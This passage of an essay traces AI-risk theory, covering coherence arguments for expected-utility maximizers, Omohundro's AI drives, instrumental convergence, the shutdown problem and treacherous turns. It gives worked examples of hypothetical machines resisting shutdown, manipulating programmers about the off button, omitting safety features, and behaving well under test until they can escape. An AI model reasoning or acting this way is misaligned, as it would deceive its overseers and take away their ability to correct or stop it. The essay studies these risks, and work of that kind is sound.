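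The insiders' account also understates how little they searched for earlier work. As late as January 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that as far as he could tell there were "no existing major works to cite" on his topic. His colleague Muehlhauser responded with a list of more than thirty works that Yudkowsky could have cited by 2001. The list includes Good's papers, the Russell and Norvig textbook and Hutter's work, but nothing by Wiener or Leveson.

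## Why an unbuilt machine was modelled as an expected-utility maximizer

By the mid-2000s the people discussing superintelligence were comfortable describing it in terms of expected utility. To justify applying those terms to a machine nobody had built, someone still had to argue that a future AI would meet the four conditions of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

### Three jobs for decision theory

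Theorists used decision theory to predict how a future machine would behave, to specify how a safe one should work, and to tell people how much to care about a small chance of a vast loss. Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on self-improving AI, did all three in one talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit.

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, conceded that the perfectly rational agent of economics describes people poorly, but predicted that it would describe AIs much better. Anyone who knew such a machine's utilities and probabilities could predict its behaviour by finding the action that most raised its expected utility.

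Designers have to choose the utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro said that people still had the chance to give these systems whatever preferences they liked. He described a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its makers define utility as the number in the register, the robot can score highly by raising the number without playing. Omohundro recommended defining utility by what the makers want to happen in the world. This is hard because the robot learns about the world only through its own sensors and records.

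Designers also have to choose the decision rule. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, begins by asking which decision theory people want an AI to follow. One possible answer is none, since a designer might prefer a machine that doesn't maximize anything. The prediction that every capable machine will turn into a maximizer implies that this choice won't last.

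Omohundro's case for caring about the subject was brief. He mentioned a forecast that the transition would come within ten to forty years, said he did not know if it was right, and argued that even the "slightest possibility" made it essential to understand the technology in detail. He gave no figures, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion people, the expected loss is:

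0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 lives

A precaution that cuts the chance by a tenth would then save 800,000 lives on average.

Mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that weighting payoffs by their probabilities can give absurd results. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected payout (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), so the total is infinite, yet nobody would pay very much to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed counting utility instead of money. Naudé adds that people should ignore outcomes with very small probabilities, because otherwise a "Pascal's mugger" could take their wallets by promising a large enough reward. But ignoring those outcomes departs from the plain expected-utility rule, and someone has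 to choose the cutoff. This difficulty concerns how people set priorities, and would be the same if the risk were an asteroid.

Analysts of nuclear and aerospace risk also used decision theory, but on behalf of the people in charge of the equipment. Suppose the plant needs its two cooling pumps, which share a room, once a year, and losing the cooling water would cost $10 billion. With a failure probability of about one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $1 million a year. If moving the backup pump to another building removed every shared cause of failure, the probability would drop to one in a million and the expected loss to $10,000 a year, so the owner should be willing to pay up to about $990,000 a year for the move. The utilities in this calculation are the owner's, and a regulator might use different ones. The analyst assigns the pumps probabilities of failing but no preferences,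 whereas Omohundro assigned the machine a utility function of its own.

### The money pump

The usual case for doing so starts with an agent whose preferences run in a circle. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate who prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. The candidate holds contract A, and a corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap:

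- A for C, which the candidate prefers: $20 paid so far
- C for B, which the candidate prefers: $40 paid so far
- B for A, which the candidate prefers: $60 paid so far

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and has the same reason as before to start another round.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, tells a similar story about pizza toppings and a penny. He calls the buyer's behaviour a dominated strategy because another strategy, keeping the first slice, does strictly better. He then argues that avoiding such waste forces an agent to behave as if it assigned numbers to outcomes. Suppose a hospital administrator cares only about saving the most lives. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who buys the transplant and turns down the machine could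 have saved more people for less money. To avoid every such mistake, the administrator must act as if each life had the same price, without necessarily having a price in mind or even approving of the idea. There are some complications with purchases too big for the budget.

The independence condition, under which an outcome that does not depend on the choice should not sway it, takes more work to defend. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference means:

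U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million)

Halving both sides gives:

0.5 × U($1 million) > 0.45 × U($5 million)

This contradicts the second preference, so no utility function fits both. Yudkowsky shows how a player with both preferences can be made to lose money. A switch selects either the certain $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million, and starts at the $1 million. In one minute, a coin toss will decide whether the player gets to play at all. Before the toss, the player prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million. If the game goes ahead, the player now prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back. The player has then lost two pennies, or one if the game is cancelled, and would have lost nothing by leaving the switch alone.

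Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, turns the reasoning from such cases to AI into an argument with explicit premises:

1. If an agent violates any of the four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), someone can offer it a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. Bales calls such an agent exploitable.
2. Developers, competition and AI systems themselves will do a great deal to make advanced AI competent. Exploitable agents are less competent, so advanced AI will not be exploitable.
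3. Advanced AI will therefore meet all four conditions and, by the theorem, act as if it maximizes expected utility.

Bales points out that the coherence argument is of little use unless knowing that an AI will act like a maximizer helps people predict what it will do.

### Omohundro's self-improving machine

Omohundro had made an earlier version of the argument, in which the machine removes its own flaws. He set it out in full in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). As he presented it in his talks, it runs roughly as follows:

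1. A powerful AI acts to achieve some goal, and its possible actions include changing its own software and hardware.
2. An improvement to itself pays off for the rest of its existence, so almost any goal gives it a reason to make improvements.
3. A change that accidentally altered its goals would, by its present standards, spoil everything it did afterwards. Before changing itself it will therefore want to state those goals explicitly.
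4. Real situations involve conflicting goals. A machine that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much each matters, and a utility function does that.
5. Preferences that no utility function can represent leave the machine open to losing resources for nothing. It will look for such vulnerabilities and remove them, unless doing so costs too much.

Omohundro concluded that every kind of self-improving system would converge on the rational agent of economics. He then derived several drives that such an agent would have, including drives to protect itself and acquire resources.

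Steve Omohundro did not think it enough to cite von Neumann and Morgenstern, since an AI that had developed in some complicated way might not obey their conditions. He thought it more convincing to show that breaking the conditions makes an agent waste resources. He called this waste a vulnerability, and defined it as anything that uses up space, time, matter or usable energy with no benefit by the agent's own standards. He chose these resources because every activity needs them.

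Omohundro argued that a machine that examined its own design would act more rationally than animals do, because it would consider every situation in which it might waste resources, including ones it had never met. Natural selection removes irrational behaviour only in situations that actually arise, and economic competitors likewise punish only the mistakes they have found. His example was a bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival. Birds had not evolved among such bumpers, and this one flew at its reflection for hours, then came back every day for a month.

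Omohundro's conclusion is stronger than that of the coherence argument. Bales considers only whether an AI would act as if it maximized expected utility, which leaves open how it works inside. Omohundro predicted that the machine would write down its utility function and protect it. He derives the explicit function from his third step, about self-modification, and the money pump argument alone would not establish it.

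### A theory that needed no design

Both arguments appealed mainly because they didn't require anyone to know how the machine would work. An engineer needs a list of parts to draw a fault tree and at least an outline of the system to look for hazards, but a theorist worried about superintelligence in 2007 had neither. Omohundro told the audience in Memphis that he did not care whether someone built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the same pressures would act on all of them.

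Yudkowsky asks how anyone can claim to know how an advanced AI would reason without having seen one. He answers that expected utility is the only framework that so many different theorems support, and describes these theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". Naudé quotes a similar claim by Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, that every task requiring intelligence can "naturally be formulated as a maximization of some expected utility".

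Judging by the dates, the theorists probably took up the vocabulary of decision theory because it was already standard in economics and AI, and worked out these arguments for it afterwards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), traces the claim that agents are exploitable unless they maximize expected utility to Omohundro's 2007 paper. By then the Singularity Institute had been doing mathematical work on rational agents for about two years, and Yudkowsky wrote his essay a decade later.

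Some of the argument's generality also came from Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system. In Memphis, he said he meant one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. A machine that fits this definition is already close to being a maximizer, whatever its architecture. His argument might therefore apply to every architecture but not to useful machines that fall outside the definition.

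### Can someone exploit every agent that breaks the rules?

Violating continuity does not seem to expose an agent to certain loss. An agent violates this condition if it prefers A to B and B to C, but considers C so terrible that it would always take B rather than risk C, however slightly, to get A. Bales shows that such an agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to remove a risk of 0.1% or one in a billion. This looks odd, but the agent gets something it cares about for its penny.

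It is also unclear whether a capable AI would avoid such preferences. A system that counted suffering in proportion to the number of people affected might assign infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering, and would then pay to avoid any chance of it. A stranger could try to exploit this with a Pascal's mugging, asking for £100 and claiming that infinite value is at stake. Bales replies that the system would first consider whether handing over the money was the best way to pursue infinite value, given that the stranger may well be lying.

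Thornley's objection concerns completeness. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg, is offered its long-lost wedding album in exchange, and prefers neither. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two piles of ten dollars would make it prefer that pile. But the agent may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with one has incomplete preferences.

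Someone can try to make money from the gap. The agent might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, since in neither swap does it prefer what it gives up to what it gets. It would end up with the egg and a dollar less. But unlike the job candidate with circular preferences, the agent has no preference that requires it to make either trade. It can protect itself by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Thornley shows that an agent that follows this rule is immune to every money pump for completeness. The rule never requires the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

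The objection also affects the arguments for the other three conditions, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley also finds that Omohundro's 2007 proof leaves out completeness and continuity. Omohundro showed that preferences should not be circular, and treated this as if it meant that the agent ranks every pair of options.

In a review defending the essay where Yudkowsky makes his case, John Wentworth complains that critics usually know only the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which Yudkowsky doesn't use. Other theorems derive an agent's probabilities instead of assuming them. One of them, the complete class theorem, concerns dominated strategies, but Thornley points out that it starts from preferences that are already complete and transitive. Savage's theorem, which defenders also cite, assumes completeness too and does not involve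 exploitation. If several of these theorems depend on the same assumption, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his examples are only intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist, not really theorems themselves.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also criticizes the coherence argument, defended the word "theorem" in the comments on Thornley's post. Shah imagined an agent that puts a price on every switch from one state of the world to another. He proved that if nobody can profit by taking the agent through a series of switches that ends where it began, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. Shah agreed, and had already said that the example assumed completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. Their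 remaining disagreement was mainly about how people should describe theorems in English.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to predict behaviour. An agent that keeps the album because of Thornley's rule acts, on that occasion, just like one that preferred the album all along. The dispute over completeness is therefore still open. For continuity, the closest anyone has come to a money pump is the penny example, in which the agent gets something for its money.

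### Would a capable machine remove the flaws?

Some successful organizations have the very flaw that the money pump punishes. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote among three plans:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each member's ranking is consistent. But Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Alice and Carol outvote Bob to choose Z over X, so the board's preferences are circular. Companies face intense competition and still use majority votes, presumably because nobody exploits the circle much in practice or because voting has other benefits. Bales admits that the analogy with companies is only suggestive. Omohundro knew of cases like this. He said in Memphis that conflicts between rational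 parts often make a whole system irrational, and he expected a self-improving system to resolve them.

Bales also argues that the protection is less valuable than it seems. To run a money pump, an adversary has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right things to trade. The dean, for example, needed all three contracts. Most real-life exploitation relies on lies, threats or superior knowledge, and an agent whose preferences meet all four conditions is as vulnerable to these as anyone else. An investor who keeps losing money to better-informed traders would do better to study the market than to look for cycles in their own preferences.

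An agent with circular preferences can also see removing the cycle as a bad idea. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is training a successor. To break the cycle, it might make the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then give up resources to get A instead of C, which the original AI considers a worse outcome. Omohundro's machine is supposed to fix itself because each repair serves its present goals, but no repair that breaks the cycle can serve all of its circular preferences.

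Perfect rationality also takes too much computation to achieve in complicated environments, as Russell and Norvig's textbook warned. Even an agent that only acts as if it had weighed every possibility must somehow solve the same problem. *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's paper, notes that he accepts that real agents can be only approximately rational. It adds that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. Bales does not regard the computational limits as decisive, since an agent can describe the world more coarsely or approximate the ideal, though both approaches have drawbacks.

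Yudkowsky replies that perfect coherence may take too much computation, but that people probably won't be able to tell if a superhuman machine goes round in circles because avoiding them is too hard. It will look coherent to them. This is a reasonable point about an observer much less capable than the machine, but it weakens the claim from one about how the machine chooses to one about what people could notice. It also applies least to the early systems that people would have the best chance of correcting.

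Whether greater intelligence makes agents more coherent is partly an empirical question, and researchers later tried to measure coherence in language models. Bales cites evidence against such a link. Many animal species come close to satisfying the conditions of expected utility theory, while humans violate them in various ways. One possible reason is that a more intelligent creature notices more distinctions and forms preferences about them, so more of its preferences can conflict.

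### What the word "maximizer" rules out

Suppose that the coherence argument succeeded anyway and every advanced AI would act as if it maximized expected utility. Taken alone, this would tell people nothing about what the AI would do, because one can describe any behaviour at all as maximizing some utility function. Write h for everything that has happened so far and a for an action, and let:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

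A utility function can be defined to give the highest possible score to whatever a system does. Both a rock and a robot that twitches at random maximize a function of this kind.

The money pump disappears under this treatment. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. Although its preferences seem circular, the agent may like having a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it spent three pennies on exactly what it wanted. Calling the money wasted assumes that the agent cares only about which fruit it ends up with. The money-pump cases include assumptions of this sort about what matters to the agent, which are not part of the theorems.

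Shah made this objection prominent in 2018. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes it as two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximize a utility function without pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense. The comment accepts this logic but argues that Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Wentworth also calls it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour can count as maximizing utility, because this is true only if the system's resources and outcomes are defined trivially. Shah replied that this was the point, since further assumptions are needed and the coherence theorems do not provide them.

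A better defence starts from how people make these systems. If developers train an AI by grading its results, training will remove habits of going in circles and any liking for doing so for its own sake. The AI will then tend to behave as if it ranked outcomes. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed machines, but it depends on facts about training, and Omohundro's argument was meant to work without such facts.

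Preferences about actions also matter for safety. A trading program could be built to make whatever trade a pure profit-maximizer would make if that trade is legal, and otherwise do nothing. Some utility function gives this program a perfect score, so it counts as an expected-utility maximizer, but it does not break the law for profit. Specialized chess programs choose only among legal moves, and they play far better than any human without seeking anything outside the game. Omohundro had warned that even a chess machine would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources. His warning applies to a machine that can act outside the game and understands that doing so would help it win. Knowing that a machine is a maximizer is not enough to conclude that it is of that kind.

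### A weaker claim about goals

Bales rejects all the premises as stated but defends weaker versions of them. On these versions, efforts to make AI more capable will probably push it towards behaving like an expected-utility maximizer, especially in situations it encounters often and where someone stands to gain from its mistakes, though it may never get very close. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence creates some pressure towards pursuing goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants Shah's point that coherence is logically consistent with any behaviour. These positions are compatible because coherence can push a system towards pursuing goals without guaranteeing that it will.

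A pressure of unknown strength falls far short of Omohundro's claim that all systems would converge. It also leaves open what the machine's goals would be, which matters more for safety than whether the machine satisfies the independence condition. Bales considers a machine that assigns 1 unit of utility to every chess game it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many. A machine with such an open-ended goal would plausibly seek resources and try to survive, even if it were only roughly coherent. A perfectly coherent machine whose goal was to win one game by this evening would have much less reason to do either.

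Shah similarly says, in his exchange with Thornley, that there are plausible arguments that AI will be goal-directed, but that they don't rest on coherence. Thornley agrees. Bales suggests using expected utility as one model among several, alongside game theory and looser ideas of what it means to pursue a goal. Choosing between these models requires knowing how developers train a machine, what they reward and what it can do. None of that information was available in 2007 because no such machine had been built.

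## Danger without malfunction: what the agent model made easy to see

The expected-utility maximizer can be a useful model of AI even if the coherence argument for it fails, because it makes one kind of danger easy to describe. A maximizer with accurate beliefs, sound reasoning and no broken parts can still do a great deal of harm if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. Improving its reliability would only make it pursue the wrong goal more consistently.

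### Wrong goals and the search for loopholes

Goal misspecification can be innocent. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that generates many designs, keeps the ones that score best and varies them. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby personal computers. Nothing had broken, and the circuit produced the kind of signal the researchers were measuring, but it was not the device they had in mind.

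Every part of that circuit met its specification, so this was not a component failure. It also differs from the accidents Leveson describes, in which parts that all work as specified interact badly. A better rule would have prevented the Mars Polar Lander crash, because nothing aboard was searching for a way to satisfy its instructions without landing. The genetic algorithm, by contrast, would have kept searching even if the researchers had ruled out radios. It tried one design after another and kept whatever scored well, so it was likely to find any gap between what they measured and what they wanted.

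Some invented numbers show how much the search matters. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is harmful, and that harmful plans outscore all the harmless ones by the machine's own measure. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. A maximizer does harm if even one of the plans it compares is harmful:

- Comparing 10 plans: 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%
- Comparing 10,000 plans: 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%

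A more capable machine can therefore be more dangerous even if its goal stays the same. *Context disaster*, an article in the online AI safety reference Arbital, illustrates this with a machine trained to make people smile. At first it can do so only by performing its tasks well. Once it controls some simple robots, it discovers that it can tickle people, and once it understands people better, it discovers that it can give them heroin. If the programmers forbid tickling, the machine still has the same reason to look for other ways to produce smiles.

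### The chess robot

Before Bostrom's paperclip-making machine became the best-known example, theorists often used Omohundro's chess robot to show where a harmless-looking goal could lead. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) gives the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it assigns very low utility to futures in which someone has unplugged it and has a reason to prevent them. This weakens the reassurance roboticists often give nervous onlookers, that they can always unplug a robot. If the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its utility function counts against doing so.

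The calculation can favour resistance even when resistance will probably fail. Suppose the robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running. Guarding the plug would take time worth 50 games and would work only one time in ten.

- Do nothing: 0 games
- Guard the plug: 0.1 × (10,000 − 50) = 995 games

A robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, even if it did not fear death, because it could not play chess while off. For the same reason, it would store copies of its data in several places and resist any attempt to make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. More computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, would help it play better, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. A robot built to prove theorems would have most of the same reasons. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very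 different final goals will share intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about staying switched on, while people at some of his lectures stood up, red in the face, and screamed. The nephew was right about the logic, but the one-sentence version assumes a robot that can act outside the game and values games far in the future.

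Omohundro thought the outcome was avoidable. He wanted designers to give machines cooperative goals and society to build a legal and enforcement structure for them, like the one that restrains human sociopaths. The second proposal resembles Leveson's safety control structure more than anything in decision theory. He also acknowledged that a machine might accept a change to its goals if the alternative was worse; for example, a defeated military system might prefer a partial change to complete destruction.

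### A mathematical version

For several years the case for instrumental convergence consisted mostly of arguments like these. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of it into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state s. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states:

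U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent chooses the sequence of actions with the highest final total.

Suppose people live in region h and the agent is indifferent to h, meaning its utility is the same whatever happens there. Let u be the highest total utility the agent can reach elsewhere without resources from h. The main theorem is that if the agent can extract resources from h with no lasting loss, and those resources would let it reach a total above u, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from h. A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about h. If its utility differs by Δ between the best and worst states of h, it will still extract resources from h whenever they would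 let it reach a total above u + Δ elsewhere.

In their toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of cells that contain 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which destroys its contents and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible outside h. Suppose h starts as 1010 and the only other region starts as 0000.

- Leave h alone: burn two of the other region's cells and use the energy to change the remaining two, for a total of 2.
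- Burn all of h: use the four units of energy to change all four cells in the other region, for a total of 4.

The agent burns h. If it assigned a utility of 0.1 to each 1 in h, Δ would be 0.4, and it would still burn h because 4 is more than 2.4. If it valued the 1s in h very highly, it would turn h into 1111. Residents who liked the pattern 1010 would lose it in all three cases.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expected a superintelligence to leave humanity alone. Some thought a powerful machine would not bother with our resources because space contains so many others. Even with other resources available, the model's agent also takes what is in h, unless collecting it uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. Other critics thought intelligent machines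 would cooperate because trade is useful. The model's agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would.

The theorems follow fairly directly from the assumptions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. But writing down the assumptions helps show where the argument doesn't apply. For example, the main theorem doesn't cover an agent that can already reach its best possible outcome without h, as might be true of a machine that only has to win one easy game. Bostrom thought even limited targets were risky because, as Burden and colleagues explain, a machine that can never be completely certain it has met its target has a reason to keep checking and to gather resources for more checks. That worry applies only to a machine that counts tiny gains in certainty as worth pursuing.

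The model's agent also knows what every action will lead to and always finds the best plan, which no real machine could do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a sufficiently powerful approximate maximizer to take the same resources if it could work out how, but they cannot say at what level of ability this would begin. Like AIXI, the agent is separate from its environment, so the model represents the pursuit of energy fairly naturally but self-preservation only awkwardly, although Omohundro's argument began with a robot that would resist being unplugged.

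### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues, who worked at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, tried to give a machine a reason to accept shutdown when it would otherwise have a reason to resist, but they did not succeed. They introduced the term corrigibility for an agent's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. By their definition, a corrigible agent also does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

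In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility function has one part for its ordinary task and another for shutting down if the programmers press the button.

Suppose that continuing with the task is worth 10 to the agent, and that there is an even chance of a press if it simply waits. It could instead spend some effort on influencing the programmers, which would reduce the value of continuing to 9. Reassuring them would lower the chance of a press to 0.1, and alarming them would raise it to 0.9. The agent's expected utility then depends on how much shutdown is worth to it:

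| Value of shutdown | Wait | Reassure the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The 8.5, for example, is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4. The agent does best by talking the programmers out of pressing the button when shutdown is worth 4, and by getting them to press it when shutdown is worth 12. Because the button exists to stop a machine that behaves badly, an agent in the second case that cannot reach the button itself might do harm on purpose to get the programmers to press it.

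When shutdown and continuing are both worth 10, the agent has no reason to interfere with the programmers, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose a wire has come loose, and repairing it would reduce the value of continuing to 9.9. If the agent repairs the button and there is an even chance of shutdown, it expects 0.5 × 9.9 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.95. If it leaves the button broken, it continues and gets 10, so it doesn't repair the wire.

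The balance is also hard to maintain. If the agent has a stroke of luck and continuing is suddenly worth 50, it again has a reason to prevent shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had considered an AI watched by someone with a finger on a detonator. The AI could take control of the detonator or of the person holding it, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the agent receives a bonus, measured in utility, whenever someone presses the button:

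bonus = expected utility of continuing − expected utility of shutting down

If continuing is worth 50 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4, a bonus of 46 for shutting down gives it 50 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when it sees that someone has pressed the button, and that it will not give up any of the value it expects from continuing just to change the chance of a press.

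The bonus also compensates the agent for damaging its own shutdown system. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop when someone presses the button would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1. If the machinery did not stop, a shutdown would be a disaster with a utility of −1,000.

- Machinery that obeys the button: 9.9 if the agent continues, and 9.9 with the bonus if it shuts down
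- Machinery that ignores the button: 10 if the agent continues, and −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 if it shuts down

The agent leaves out the safety feature, and would do so however bad the disaster was.

The agent can also use the button to escape bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it can expect 5 on average. But it can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then it continues only after heads, so continuing is worth 10, and the bonus makes shutdown worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues compared this to a standard criticism of evidential decision theory, that it leads agents to manage the news. They suggested that another way of reasoning about the consequences of actions might fix the problem. The dispute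 over Newcomb's problem thus had some bearing on how to design an off switch. Soares and colleagues thought the problem with the machinery would be harder to fix.

They did not favor adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because an agent with a reason to deceive would search for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalties did not cover. They compared this approach to adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. Omohundro had made a similar point in Memphis about stopping a machine from modifying itself. If its designers made it feel revulsion at changing its own code, it might build another machine to run the changed code.

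Emergency stops work in factories because a lathe has no actions that affect the switch. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that a simple agent is also easy to shut down, but say problems start when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or persuading people not to use it. They use the button only as a small model of correction in general. Even defining shutdown is difficult for an agent that is partway through constructing a building, since stopping all the cranes at once could endanger people nearby.

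They examined only particular ways of combining two utility functions, so they did not prove that the problem is insoluble, and they allowed that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization altogether. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) argues that designers could make shutdown the machine's goal and still overcome the problem of the machine manipulating people into pressing the button. Another possibility is to give up completeness. An agent with a preferential gap between running for a short time and running for a long time would lack the preference that would otherwise lead it to resist shutdown.

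### Tests that the machine can recognize

A cautious developer might prefer to test the machine in a restricted environment and release it only if it behaves well. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes Bostrom's 2014 reply that behaving well during the test is useful to friendly and unfriendly machines alike, because both need to get out to achieve their goals. An unfriendly machine that understood this would cooperate until it was too strong for people to stop. Bostrom called the change in behaviour a treacherous turn.

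The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose the developer initially thinks the machine is as likely to be friendly as unfriendly. A friendly machine always passes the test, and an unfriendly one that does not understand the test passes one time in ten. After a pass, the probability that the machine is friendly is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

After three independent passes, the probability that the machine is friendly is about 0.999. But if an unfriendly machine would recognize the test and always pass it, that probability is still 0.5 after a thousand passes.

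Reliability engineers already knew that tests could mislead them, for more ordinary reasons. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that engineers can predict how often a program will fail in use only if their test cases are statistically representative of that use. Reliability is always specific to an environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to infer a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, later made some progress by calculating a worst-case limit from how often each segment of the code runs. Arbital makes the same statistical point with an example of two barrels, in which random draws from one guarantee nothing about the other.

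Even representative tests provide only modest assurance. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each further improvement takes longer. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, it took 6,380 units of running time to raise the mean time to failure to about 289 units, and 74,364 units to raise it to 1,054. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To be 95% confident of meeting it from testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years.

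However, more testing and more realistic inputs might not help against a treacherous turn, because a machine that looks for signs of a test can use any remaining difference between the test and the real world. People can still stop the machine during the test, and that difference is very hard to remove.

Something similar can happen without any planning. Around 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To keep them from evolving to replicate faster, he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. After a while, replication rates began to rise anyway. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test environment, whose inputs never changed, and to stop replicating there. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some organisms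 now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so a proportion of them passed the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

Muehlhauser offers this example as a reply to people who find treacherous turns unrealistic even for a superintelligence. It shows that selection can produce programs that behave differently under test. But the organisms had no goals and did not understand what Ofria was doing, and he corrected the problem once he noticed it. Bostrom's machine would have to understand its testers and care about something beyond the test.

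Bostrom's argument is also hard to check by observing behaviour, since a dangerous machine and a safe one would behave alike until it was too late. Evidence might still come from examining the inside of the machine, or from weaker machines that pretend to be safe but do it badly. Whether current models do this is now partly an empirical question.

Arbital adds some ways testing could fail without deception. The fastest project might have leaders who don't bother to be careful. Or every machine might fail the test until somebody gets frustrated enough to lower the standard. System safety engineers would recognize both as organizational problems, but they tended to be side remarks in the early literature.

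### Why more safeguards may not be enough

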